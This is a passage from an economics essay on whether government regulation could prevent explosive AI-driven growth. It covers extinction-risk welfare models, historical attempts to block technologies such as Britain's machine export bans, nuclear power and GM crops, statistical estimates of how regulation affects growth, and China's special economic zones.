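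At a 1% yearly risk of extinction, they should continue until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption. How long that takes depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. If every doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, they should continue for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk has reached one in three. If each doubling is worth half as much as the last, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. Jones calls the yearly risks "completely made up", so the comparison between cases matters more than any single figure.

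In a second model, society faces the whole risk of extinction at once, when it adopts AI. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting. The figures for 30% growth, the threshold for explosive growth, come from applying Jones's formula to that rate.

| Effect of AI | Each doubling worth about the same | Each worth half the last | Each worth a quarter of the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
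| 30% growth | 63% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 30% growth and death rates halved | 77% | 30% | 27% |

Explosive growth justifies hardly more risk than 10% growth unless people value each doubling of income about equally. A huge increase in output may bring a much smaller increase in welfare, which weakens the claim that governments will permit AI because the gains are so large. Longer lives justify far more risk because they directly offset the risk of death. A government that followed Jones's reasoning would care more about whether AI could cure cancer than about whether growth reached 30%.

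Poorer people should accept more risk from AI, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Suppose each doubling of consumption is worth half as much as the last, and each year of using AI brings 10% growth and a 2% risk of extinction. Americans should then refuse AI immediately, while people who consume a quarter as much should use it for about 12 years, at a total risk of 22%. Extinction would also kill people in rich countries, so those countries would have a strong reason to pressure or pay poor ones to refuse.

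Growiec and Prettner also find that a government acting for humanity as a whole would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction. If it could not eliminate the risk, it might prefer to do without AI that can replace all human labour. But their argument about competition implies that such restraint would be hard to sustain.

### The case for gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman consider harms short of extinction, such as disinformation or mass unemployment. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be harmful, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back to the old one. Schools, for example, might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that the chatbots harm students.

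Waiting is valuable because every year without a disaster makes one less likely. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, and that the harm would take an average of ten years to appear. If nothing has gone wrong after ten years, the chance falls to about 8%, and after twenty years to about 3%. The government should therefore start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as it grows more confident. Adoption typically starts slowly and then accelerates.

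Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth makes it more harmful to be unable to abandon the technology. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the future, so a short delay matters less. In their model, a sector should adopt the technology only if the potential damage exceeds the value of what the technology produces there by less than a certain margin. That margin is proportional to the rate at which society discounts the future minus the technology's growth rate. With a discount rate of 5%, raising growth from 3% to 4% halves the margin, if the technology's current quality and the probability of a disaster stay the same.

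The formula does not apply directly to explosive growth, because the model requires the discount rate to exceed the growth rate, and few people would discount the future by more than 30% a year. The model also assumes that society learns about the dangers equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If some dangers appear only in use, early adoption in a few low-risk sectors becomes more attractive, because society would learn less by waiting in every sector.

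In the model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Taxes tailored to each sector could correct this. A government that cannot set such taxes can still do some good by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Such a ban would look much like a rule that protects an occupation, and members of that occupation would have good reason to defend it on safety grounds. They would still have an interest in keeping the ban as accumulating evidence weakened the safety argument for it.

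### The chance that every government refuses

Even if most governments have reasons, good or bad, to refuse automation, one large permissive country could be enough to raise world growth. Suppose each of 195 countries has a 95% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.95<sup>195</sup>, or about 0.005%. If only three countries have the chips, industry and territory to matter, the chance that all three refuse is 86%. If every other country copies one country's decision, the chance that all refuse is 95%. The table also shows results for other probabilities.

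| Number of independent decisions | 80% chance of refusal each | 95% each | 99% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 14% |
| 20 | 1% | 36% | 82% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | 51% | 86% | 97% |
| 1 | 80% | 95% | 99% |

The number of countries deciding independently matters at least as much as how likely each one is to refuse. Because small countries have limited land and chips, a number near the bottom of the table is more realistic than 195.

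Governments' decisions can be linked even if governments don't copy one another. Suppose there is a 50% chance that displaced workers will be politically powerful everywhere. If they are, each country has a 99.9% chance of refusing permission. Otherwise, each has a 90.1% chance. The average is still 95%, but the chance that all 195 countries refuse is now about 41%. Someone unsure how strong such worldwide pressures are should therefore not treat the 195 countries as 195 independent chances of permission.

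Governments can use treaties to coordinate their decisions. A government that would permit AI because it fears its rivals might block it if it trusted them to block it too. Assuming three great powers decide independently and each has a 50% chance of blocking AI, the chance that all three block it is 12.5%. A treaty that raised each probability to 95% would raise that chance to 86%. Governments would need a way to detect cheating, and detecting it becomes harder as training gets cheaper.

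Professional norms can lead countries to adopt similar rules without any agreement between them. Doctors in different countries read the same journals and attend the same conferences, and many smaller countries' drug regulators rely on assessments by American or European agencies. If those agencies required human supervision of medical AI, many other countries could adopt the same rule.

Strong states can also pressure others to restrict automation. They can make access to their markets conditional on following their rules, or withhold chips, as the United States already does for other reasons. A powerful country that wants foreign markets for its AI companies can use the same pressure to get other governments to permit automation.

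Governments can copy permission as well as refusal. If a respected regulator approves AI doctors and nothing goes wrong, other governments have less reason to refuse. Copying therefore makes it more likely that all governments refuse, but also that many permit automation at about the same time. If many did, world growth would rise sooner than if a single country had to outgrow the rest.

To prevent explosive growth, governments also have to keep refusing. Suppose three countries matter, all of them refuse at first, and each independently has a 2% chance of reversing its decision in any year. The chance that all three are still refusing after 30 years is 16%. If they always decide together, it is 55%. Reversing a decision to permit automation could be much harder, because by then machines might produce a large part of the country's output.

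## Past attempts to block new technologies

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, partly because attempts to stop new machines have failed before. They find no compelling evidence that regulators could have done more than delay earlier leaps in production. Their main example is Britain's failed attempt to keep its industrial machinery from foreigners. Governments have had more success against nuclear power, genetically modified crops and human cloning, though they usually gave up much less by blocking them.

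### Britain's export bans

In the 1690s, Parliament banned the export of the frame for knitting silk stockings, its first such ban on a machine. Between 1774 and 1786 it extended the ban to other textile machines and to equipment for making metal goods, paper, glass, pottery and leather. Other laws forbade skilled workers to emigrate. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) traces the enforcement of these laws from 1780 to 1843 through Board of Trade records. Officials showed great ingenuity, but the policy became more contradictory and less enforceable over time.

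Foreign governments wanted the technology that Britain was withholding. France employed John Holker, a Catholic born near Manchester, to collect English tools and recruit experienced workers, according to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*. Workers were difficult to stop because they carried much of the important knowledge in their heads. One emigrant, Samuel Mearbeck, reached Boston with his cutlery tools. American customs officers asked whether he had sworn a false oath to leave England, and he answered with a line from a satirical poem about oaths, which made them laugh and ask him to repeat it so they could write it down.

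Parliament let artisans emigrate from 1824 and lifted the ban on exporting machinery in 1843. William Gladstone, who moved the repeal, called the ban "nugatory", according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Smugglers shipped machines in pieces. When customs officers seized pieces, hardly anyone else wanted them, so the owners bought them back for a nominal sum and exported them. The ban also covered old types of machine but not valuable new ones.

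Gladstone's figures suggest that the ban achieved little. Foreign manufacturers who depended on smuggled machines paid 50% more for them than their British competitors did. Even some opponents of repeal put the cost of machinery at no more than 5% of the value of the goods it made, so the ban would have raised the cost of foreign goods by about 2.5%. It also encouraged foreigners to build their own machines. Belgium's machinery exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, although 1838 was an unusually speculative year. In 1826, an MP had already complained, in Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, that skilled artisans were leaving daily to make abroad the machines that British firms could not sell there.

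Gladstone wanted the ban repealed, so he had good reason to make it look useless. But he admitted that Britain seemed to have a monopoly for some time, so the ban may have worked better in its early decades.

British manufacturers could use the machines freely throughout the ban, so its failure is poor evidence about whether a government can keep machines out of its own hospitals. The ban tested whether one country could keep a technology from others that wanted it, as the United States is now trying to do with advanced chips. Even that comparison is loose, because a good mechanic could rebuild a spinning machine from memory and nobody can do that with ASML's chipmaking equipment.

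### Guilds and machine-breakers

Guilds and rioters tried to keep machines out of their towns. Guilds had less power when they faced more competition, as the model of competing cities predicts. In the late seventeenth century, Lille's textile industry relaxed its guild rules on training after rural Flemish weavers without a guild began to undercut it, according to VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research.

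Outside the guilds, workers sometimes delayed machines by force. Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* compares the reception of the spinning jenny, which spun several threads at once, in different parts of England. Crowds in Lancashire burned the first jennies in 1768 and 1769, but opposition soon faded because the growing cotton industry gave displaced workers other jobs. In Somerset, riots in 1776 and 1781 kept jennies out of general use until the late 1780s, nearly twenty years later than in Lancashire.

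Workers' resistance also depended on how their work was organised. Yorkshire workers accepted the scribbling engine, which prepared wool for spinning, because scribbling was only one of several tasks they did in small workshops. In the west of England, scribbling was a separate trade and the machine threatened scribblers' entire livelihood, so they resisted it from 1791 until a trade boom in 1795. After arson attacks and threats in Wiltshire in 1802, most clothiers put off buying new cloth-finishing machines for several years.

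The Luddites began breaking stocking frames around Nottingham in 1811 and had destroyed more than 800 by 1812, according to Knitting Together's *Luddite frame breaking*. The government sent 12,000 troops and made frame-breaking punishable by death. The main wave was over by December 1812, which EBSCO attributes partly to the repression and partly to an improving economy. In Yorkshire the Luddites attacked new machines that were replacing skilled cloth finishers. But the type of frame used in Nottingham was about two centuries old, and the knitters mostly objected to low wages and untrained labour. Griffin points out that breaking an employer's machines was an established way to bargain.

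Most of these workers could not vote, and the state sided with their employers. Their defeat is weak evidence about whether doctors or lawyers could block automation, since those professions get their power from laws that the state enforces. Where workers did hold machines back, the delay lasted between a few years and two decades and did little to slow Britain as a whole, because other regions adopted the machines.

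### Nuclear power

Several rich countries refused nuclear power while their neighbours used it. France decided on a large nuclear programme after the 1973 oil crisis, without a public or parliamentary debate. It connected 52 reactors to its grid between 1975 and 1990, according to AEI's *How Europe Undermined Its Own Energy Security*, and nuclear power came to supply about 70% of its electricity.

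AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study from a research group that studies the future of AI, describes how others stopped:

| Country | How it stopped | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Stricter safety rules, often changed during construction | No reactor begun between 1979 and 2012 was completed; about 20% of electricity is still nuclear |
| Germany | Protests and costs, then a political decision after the Fukushima accident | No construction started after 1982; eight reactors shut in 2011 and the last in April 2023 |
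| Italy | Referendum in 1987 after the Chernobyl accident | All four plants shut by 1990; 94% of voters rejected new ones in 2011 |

A country can block a technology for a generation without deciding to, as the United States did with nuclear reactors. It never banned them, but reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, and utilities eventually stopped ordering them. AI Impacts cannot tell whether activists intended this or whether regulators had no reason to care if plants were built.

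France's permission for nuclear power only partly made up for refusal elsewhere, because French electricity can reach Italy but not an American factory. Refusal also meant the technology improved more slowly. Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity lowered construction costs by a constant fraction, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. With fewer plants to learn from, most countries lost those gains. South Korea kept building and now pays about a quarter of what Americans pay for construction. This is less of a problem for AI, since a developer can improve a model in its own data centre, but robots and automated factories probably need practice in real workplaces.

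The American block on nuclear power may now be ending. In spring 2025 the White House issued orders aimed at adding 300 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, partly to power AI, according to ITIF's *Lessons From France's Nuclear Program* (2025). That would take about 270 reactors the size of the two that American utilities have started and finished since 1978. So far it is only a target, but it shows that a government may reconsider once it has more to lose by refusing.

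### Genetically modified crops

American farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale in 1996, and GM varieties now cover more than 90% of the country's maize, soya and cotton fields. Argentina followed at once. A Brazilian court blocked GM soya in 1998, but farmers smuggled in seed from Argentina, and the government legalised the crop in stages between 2003 and 2005.

The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. Its farmers grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, on well under 1% of their arable land and mostly in Spain. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban even approved GM crops from their fields, and more than half have done so. The block has lasted almost three decades and shows little sign of collapsing as Brazil's did, perhaps because European farmers receive large subsidies and face less pressure to cut costs.

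European governments banned growing genetically modified (GM) crops but allowed imports of them, so trade has made up for much of the lost production. The EU imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soya beans and meal a year, mostly GM, to feed its animals. Imports could not make up for a ban on automating local services such as nursing.

The EU also gave up little by refusing GM crops. Farming accounts for less than 2% of the EU's output, so even if GM crops had raised all European farm production by a fifth, the economy would have gained less than 0.4%.

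### Human cloning

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Dozens of governments, including Britain's in 2001, then banned the cloning of human babies. The United Nations' 2005 declaration against human cloning is not binding, and the United States still has no federal ban. Even so, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives cloning and the genetic modification of humans as examples of valuable technologies that countries have barely pursued, "without explicit coordination between those countries". The Chinese government imprisoned a scientist in China who edited the genes of human embryos that became babies. No country became a centre for cloning, which suggests that moral revulsion or the norms of the medical profession can turn almost every government against a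 technology.

But cloning offered no quick profit. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) points out that cloning would take decades to give a country any real advantage. A brilliant physicist's clone, born in 1998, would be 28 now and perhaps finishing a doctorate. Many cloned animals also die before or soon after birth, so parents and doctors had good reasons to avoid human cloning regardless of the law. Cloning is good evidence that governments can all refuse a technology without a treaty, but not that they would do so if it meant giving up large benefits.

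### How much the refusers gave up

Katja Grace, a founder of AI Impacts, collected her cases to show that slowing down a dangerous technology is neither radical nor futile. They include cloning, nuclear power, GM foods, fracking and much medical research. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A infections killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think.

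Some valuable technologies went undeveloped for years even though nobody was blocking them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the value forgone in the three cases the group has investigated. The estimates are very large for geoengineering (such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet) and human challenge trials (in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine faster). The next table compares those estimates, and the case study's figures for nuclear power, with the size of the economies concerned. As a benchmark, the last row shows what the world would gain in the first year if its economy grew by 30% instead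 of 3%.

| Case | Estimated value forgone | Share of a year's output |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, Germany (half its plants) | $1.6 billion a year | 0.04% of Germany's |
| Nuclear power, United States | $16 billion a year | 0.06% of America's |
| Nuclear power, Italy | €1.8 billion a year | 0.1% of Italy's |
| Challenge trials for COVID vaccines | $1–10 trillion, once | 1–9% of the world's |
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by 2050 | 1–9% of the world's today |
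| Explosive growth | $31 trillion in the first year | 27% of the world's |

The nuclear figures leave out deaths from air pollution and damage to the climate, which probably matter more. Replacing coal with nuclear power for a fifth of America's electricity could save up to 20,000 lives a year. Still, nuclear power was never close to transforming an economy, because coal and gas could generate electricity at a similar price. Barnett and colleagues argue that this is why governments could restrict it without much economic loss.

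Geoengineering is evidence against the view that a technology needs only one willing country to go ahead. It might cost only $1 billion to $10 billion a year, which many governments could pay alone, and the benefits could be a thousand times larger. Yet no government has tried it at scale, and opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments.

These cases differ from AI mainly in who would receive the gains. A country that used geoengineering to cool the planet would share the benefits with everyone and take the blame for any droughts that followed. Likewise, a drug company that had tested its COVID vaccine two months earlier might have saved many lives without earning much more. AI Impacts considers uncertainty about who could capture the value the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. It expects companies to capture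 the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. Regulators would face the same incentives, though, because the public blames them for approving something harmful but seldom for refusing something good.

The governance researcher Matthijs Maas has a longer list, with about 160 candidate cases by Maas's count, many of which still need checking. Maas introduces the project in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), where the examples are mostly weapons and state prestige projects, such as nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. These examples are evidence about whether military rivalry makes restraint impossible. For instance, states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. However, the decision not to build a weapon did not reduce the world's economic growth.

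A few of Maas's cases do involve production. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, while the Dutch used wind-powered ones from the 1590s. So uncertainty about the law, like the law itself, can hold back a machine. The decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century is a less convincing example. Maas attributes it partly to petrol cars seeming more masculine, but the poor range of early batteries could explain it just as well.

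None of these technologies promised gains on the scale of full automation. But governments may never face a single decision on that scale. If the United States has about 40,000 radiologists who earn about $500,000 each, replacing them all would save about $20 billion a year, close to the $16 billion that AI Impacts estimates for nuclear power. A legislature deciding who may sign a scan report therefore faces about the same economic incentive that American regulators resisted for decades with nuclear power. The incentive becomes much stronger only when many such rules add up, or when one rule blocks something the rest of the economy needs, such as freight.

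### Whether anyone has held back a technology this valuable

Erdil and Besiroglu identify the beginnings of farming and the machines of the Industrial Revolution as the closest comparisons to AI. Two cases would prove little even if both were good comparisons, because if people had a 50% chance of durably blocking each technology, both would still have spread a quarter of the time. Farming is also a poor test of regulation, since it began thousands of years before there were states to regulate it.

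Some governments resisted the Industrial Revolution, for decades in Russia and Austria-Hungary. World growth rose anyway, because Britain and then other countries industrialized. This is the best historical support for Davidson's claim that one permissive country would be enough for explosive growth. But growth rose slowly, for many reasons besides political resistance, and world output was still growing by only about 1% a year in the middle of the nineteenth century.

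In their 2025 essay, Barnett and colleagues make the stronger claim that efforts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers quick, overwhelming advantages, and that full automation is therefore inevitable. The three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, and the essay ends with a job advertisement for engineers. They point out that inventors often have the same idea at about the same time. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult, for example, independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. The Aztecs and the Spanish also developed irrigation, currency and tax bureaucracies separately.

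This is good evidence that suppressing an idea in one place won't keep it from appearing elsewhere. It is much weaker evidence about whether governments can stop people from using a technology, because nobody was trying to stop people from smelting aluminium. It is also weak evidence about how soon an idea will appear elsewhere. When the Spanish arrived in 1519, the Aztecs had no iron tools, although people in the Middle East had been making them for more than two thousand years. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use.

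They also cite the American government's attempt in the 1990s to restrict strong encryption, which collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. An AI model can spread the same way once someone leaks or publishes it, but robot factories and medical licences can't.

A deeper problem is that nobody can tell how valuable a technology would have been until people have used it widely. In 1776 the spinning jenny looked like a threat to the spinners of Somerset, not like part of a revolution that would multiply the world's output. Suppose governments or guilds had suppressed five of ten technologies with that potential early on. Historians would now recognize only the other five as revolutionary, and would find that nobody had stopped any of them. The claim that no one has durably held back a technology of this scale would therefore look true even if suppression were common.

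Suppressed technologies are also easy to overlook, since Verfassungsblog notes that unbuilt technologies become obscure footnotes and that people tend to assume afterwards that they would never have worked. The collections of restrained technologies have the opposite bias, because Grace and Maas looked for restraint and did not count technologies that spread despite opposition. Neither kind of evidence can show how often blocking succeeds. Maas thinks AI will be harder to restrain than many of the technologies on the list, because it is profitable at every stage of development and no single institution controls it.

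Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion is therefore reasonable as a guess about incentives, but history supports it less than their examples suggest. It also concerns lasting prevention, whereas a long delay would be enough to make many forecasts wrong. After 1978, American utilities went 35 years without starting a reactor that they later finished. If machines could do every job by 2035 and governments held them back for another 35 years, explosive growth could not begin before 2070. A forecast of explosive growth by 2050 would then be wrong, while Erdil and Besiroglu, who put the odds at about even by the end of the century, could still be right. However, such a delay would have to cover every country large enough to matter, and among the cases here, only cloning and geoengineering have met anything close to worldwide refusal.

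## Statistical estimates of how regulation affects growth

Historical cases show that governments sometimes hold back a technology, but historians choose which cases to study, so those cases may not be typical. Statistical studies reduce this problem by comparing many technologies, industries or countries at once. Most find that regulation slows growth, by about 0.1 to just over 2 percentage points a year.

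### Lobbying and the spread of technologies

Comin and Hobijn (2006), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, followed 20 major technologies through 23 leading industrial economies over 215 years. They had no direct measure of lobbying, so they looked for its effects by comparing technologies that threatened an existing business, as railways threatened canals, with technologies that had no close predecessor whose owners stood to lose. If lobbying slows adoption, countries where legislators are easy to influence should be especially slow to adopt technologies that threaten an existing business.

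The data fit this prediction. Technologies with a close predecessor spread more slowly than others where the government was military or less democratic, the courts were ineffective, or the legislature faced few checks. Comin and Hobijn describe the same pattern for railways in nineteenth-century China and for telephones in Japan under military rule from 1932 to 1945.

The comparison rules out many other explanations. Poverty, for example, should slow the adoption of all technologies, whether or not they have a predecessor. But a country that has just paid for a canal network has an ordinary business reason to delay railways. If such countries also tended to have weak courts, the data would show the same pattern without any lobbying. The sample also includes only technologies that became important, so it omits any that lobbies suppressed completely.

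In Comin and Hobijn's model, lobbies have little power against a greatly superior technology. Companies adopt a new machine immediately, despite regulation, if

d × (a/(a + τ))<sup>α</sup> ≥ 1

Here d is the new machine's output divided by the old one's, a is the cost of either machine without regulation, τ is the cost regulation adds, and α measures how strongly output responds to using more machines. If α is 0.5 and regulation doubles the new machine's cost, companies adopt it if it produces at least 41% more than the old one. If it produces ten times as much, they adopt it even if regulation makes it 100 times as expensive.

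This supports the view that governments could not hold back AI for long, but governments in the model can only raise a machine's cost, not ban it. The model also assumes that every barrier eventually fails.

### Federal rules in the United States

Dawson and Seater (2008), in *Federal Regulation and Aggregate Economic Growth*, measured regulation by the number of pages in the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains every American federal rule in force. The Code grew from 19,335 pages in 1949 to 134,261 in 2005. Using an equation from growth theory, they estimated that the added rules had lowered growth by about one percentage point a year, leaving output in 2005 at 56% of what it would have been under the rules of 1949.

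The version published in 2013 estimated that regulation reduced growth by two percentage points a year, according to the Mercatus Center's *Regulation*. At that rate, American output in 2011 would have been about three and a half times as large if regulation had stayed at its 1949 level.

The estimate doubled between versions, so it is probably fragile. The later figure also implies that the United States could have grown by about 5.5% a year for more than half a century, which no country at the technological frontier has done. Because the data cover only one country, the effect of regulation is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that changed over the period. For example, the page count rose quickly in the 1970s, when oil prices also soared and productivity growth slowed.

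Pages are a crude measure too, since a one-line ban can cost more than a hundred pages of technical standards. Tara Sinclair and Kathryn Vesey used regulatory agencies' budgets instead and found no statistical link with growth or employment, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Federal Regulations Impede Economic Growth?* (2013). An agency with a small budget can still write a costly rule, so this result doesn't show that regulation has no effect. But if the result depends on how regulation is measured, neither study is strong evidence about its effect on growth.

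Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto used a more precise measure in a 2016 study for the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours less regulation. They counted binding words such as "shall" and "must" in federal rules and used software to estimate which industries each rule affected. Their data cover 22 industries from 1977 to 2012, so they could compare industries that gained many rules with those that gained few. They fitted a model in which regulation distorts companies' decisions about investing in better products and processes. In the model, keeping regulation at its 1980 level would have raised growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year until 2012, leaving the economy about 25% larger than it actually was that year.

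Comparing industries is better than using a single national total, but the figure for the whole economy comes from a simulation, so it depends on whether the model correctly describes why companies invest. Governments may also write more rules for industries already in trouble, as they did for banks after the 2008 financial crisis. The rules would then look more harmful than they were.

### Comparisons between countries

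*The Impact of Economic Regulation on Growth* (Broughel and Hahn, 2020), another Mercatus paper, reviews 25 peer-reviewed studies that compare countries. The studies use World Bank and OECD indices of how hard it is to start a business, enter a market or dismiss workers. Nearly all the studies found that stricter rules are associated with lower growth or productivity.

One of the largest estimates in the review comes from Simeon Djankov and colleagues, who studied 135 countries between 1993 and 2002. After adjusting for education, corruption and region, they found that the quarter of countries with the least burdensome business rules grew 2.3 percentage points a year faster than the quarter with the most burdensome. Another study estimated that productivity growth in rich countries between 1995 and 2003 would have been 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points higher if they had regulated non-manufacturing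 industries as lightly as the least restrictive among them. The gain depended on how strict a country's rules were at the start.

Such comparisons can mislead, mainly because countries with simple business rules usually have other advantages, such as reliable courts, and researchers cannot control for all of them. Five of the 25 studies tried to isolate the effect of regulation with instrumental variables, which are outside influences that change regulation but should affect growth only through that change. Six studies, at least one of which also used instrumental variables, compared industries within countries, assuming that a given rule restricts some industries more than others. This removes the effect of any advantage that all of a country's industries share.

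The indices also have problems. The World Bank abandoned its Ease of Doing Business index in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for several countries. *Assessing the Impact of Regulatory Reform in Developing Countries* likewise finds that reform is associated with better economic performance, but warns that weak data and methods make the result less reliable.

Two of the studies that Broughel and Hahn reviewed found that laws protecting workers from dismissal can be associated with faster growth. In one of them, a little protection increased growth but a lot reduced it. Protection may help because workers who expect to keep their jobs put more effort into learning them.

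More recent work for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives smaller estimates. *Regulation and Growth* (Andrews, Égert and colleagues, 2025) examines how deregulating energy, transport and communications affected the industries that buy from them. On average, deregulation between 1980 and 2023 raised productivity across the economy by about 5%, or slightly more than a tenth of a percentage point a year. In the fastest decade, 1995 to 2005, it added about 0.25 points a year. The estimated gains are more than twice as large for manufacturing, which relies heavily on these inputs. This fits the task models, in which restricting freight does more damage than restricting a service that other industries don't need.

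Andrews and Égert (2026), in *Regulation and growth reloaded*, estimate that past reforms of retail regulation raised productivity by 1% in the industries that buy retail services. For reforms of professional services such as law and accountancy, the estimated gain in the industries that buy them was 1.5%. Many such reforms happened while computers were spreading and European countries were opening their markets to one another, so those changes may have caused some of the gains.

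The 1.5% estimate is for reforms that changed which people and firms could compete in professional services, for example by relaxing entry requirements or abolishing fixed fees. Professional services contain many of the tasks that governments might reserve for people, but letting machines do those tasks would be a much larger change than these reforms, so 1.5% is not a good estimate of the effect of such laws.

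### Shenzhen and other special economic zones

A special economic zone is an area where a government relaxes rules that still apply in the rest of the country. It is the closest thing to a test of a permissive jurisdiction inside a restrictive one.

The most famous special economic zone is in Shenzhen, which had about 330,000 people when China created the zone in part of it in 1980. Foreign companies there could own factories, pay lower taxes and hire workers on contracts that allowed dismissal, while central planning still governed most of the Chinese economy. Shenzhen's output grew by about 58% a year between 1980 and 1984. According to official figures, it grew by an average of 20.7% a year from 1980 to 2019.

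Most of Shenzhen's growth came from migration and from China's general catching up with richer countries. The city's population grew by between 10% and 11% a year, reaching about 17 million by 2019, so output per person grew by about 9% a year. In China as a whole, output per person grew by a little over 8% a year as the country reformed and adopted foreign technology. Shenzhen's advantage was only about one percentage point a year.

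This arithmetic does not isolate the effect of the rules. Migrants and investors came partly because of the rules, and the one point may include advantages unrelated to them, such as Shenzhen's border with Hong Kong. Hong Kong manufacturers supplied most of the early foreign capital, and wages in Shenzhen were far below what they paid at home.

Three other zones opened at about the same time under similar rules. Between 1980 and 1984, Zhuhai, next to Macau, grew by about 32% a year and Xiamen by 13%. Shantou grew by only 9%, slightly less than China as a whole. Relaxed rules were therefore not enough to produce explosive growth, even in a poor region with plenty of room to catch up.

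*Economic Reforms and Industrial Policy in a Panel of Chinese Cities* (Alder, Shao and Zilibotti, 2013) gives a better estimate of what special economic zones achieve. It compares how output changed in places that received a zone and places that had not, using data on 276 cities and prefectures from 1988 to 2010. A zone raised output by about 20%, or roughly two years of Chinese growth at the time, but growth did not stay higher afterwards. Most of the increase came from investment in buildings and equipment, and a smaller part came from higher productivity.

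To check whether the government had put zones in cities that were about to boom anyway, Alder, Shao and Zilibotti looked separately at inland provinces, where officials had chosen cities by administrative criteria, and found a similar effect. The version of the study published in 2016 also found that neighbouring places tended to gain, which suggests that the zones did not grow just by taking business from them.

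The 20% estimate is weak evidence about Shenzhen, because the data begin eight years after it became a zone. By then the rest of China had relaxed many of its rules, so becoming a zone changed less for a city than it had for Shenzhen in 1980.

The finding suggests that the estimates for whole countries could reflect one-time gains in output rather than permanently faster growth. If a reform raises output by 20% over ten years and then has no further effect, growth will be 1.8 points a year higher during those ten years. The 2.3 points that Djankov and colleagues found over a decade could likewise be a one-time gain of about 25%.

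In Shenzhen, as in the models of explosive growth, investment could increase the supply of labour. A company that built a second factory could staff it with migrants from the countryside, just as a company in the models could staff it with machines. Shenzhen's early growth shows how quickly a small economy can expand when investment brings in workers as well as equipment. But most of the migrants had left work elsewhere in China, so the country gained less than Shenzhen did. The pool of migrants was also limited, and by 2019 Shenzhen's growth had slowed to 6.7%. Machine workers would not have to leave other jobs, and their number could keep rising with investment.

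The zones also show how permission can spread. In 1984, China opened 14 more coastal cities to foreign investment. Shenzhen auctioned the right to use a plot of land in December 1987, a few months before China amended its constitution to allow such sales. *Bottom Up Institutional Change and Growth in China* traces 25 major reforms through county records and finds that new practices often spread between localities before the central government approved them. Local governments could do this partly because the central government tolerated it, and a government determined to prevent automation might not tolerate it.

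### From ordinary regulation to full automation

Explosive growth would require world growth to rise by about 27 percentage points, more than ten times the largest of these estimates. Regulation may still have enough effect to prevent it, because the estimates come from economies where investment could add machines but not workers. The same rule can reduce growth far more once investment can also add AI workers.

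Suppose, for example, that slow permits delay investment by three years on average. In an economy that grows at 3% and where capital earns 30% of income, as in the digital-worker model, the delay eventually lowers output by about 4%, and growth then returns to 3%. A study of the decade in which output fell behind might find that the delay reduced growth by 0.4 percentage points a year. In the fully automated economy described earlier, the same delay cuts growth from 30% to 19% for as long as permits remain slow. The study's estimate could not be used to predict this larger effect without a model of how automation changes the economy.

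Some of the rules that could matter most have had no measurable effect so far. A law requiring every lorry to have a human driver cost nothing in 1990, because no machine could drive one. Page counts and business indices from that time could not be used to measure what the law would cost in an economy with self-driving lorries and robot factories. These estimates therefore set no upper limit on the cost of refusing to allow automation.

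The estimates also do not show that permission would cause explosive growth. A country that had repealed all its business rules in 1990 would still have needed a driver for every lorry. If the remaining obstacles to full automation are technical, repealing rules now would also bring only ordinary gains. *Artificial intelligence* (Le Quesne, Counsell and Sin, 2026), a literature review for New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, traces the disagreement between modest and explosive forecasts largely to whether AI mainly automates existing tasks or also speeds up innovation, a question that past data on regulation cannot settle.

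## What governments allow AI to do in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, software was driving taxis and lorries on public roads and writing prescriptions, so governments had to decide whether to allow these uses. Their decisions differed widely, even between neighbouring cities.

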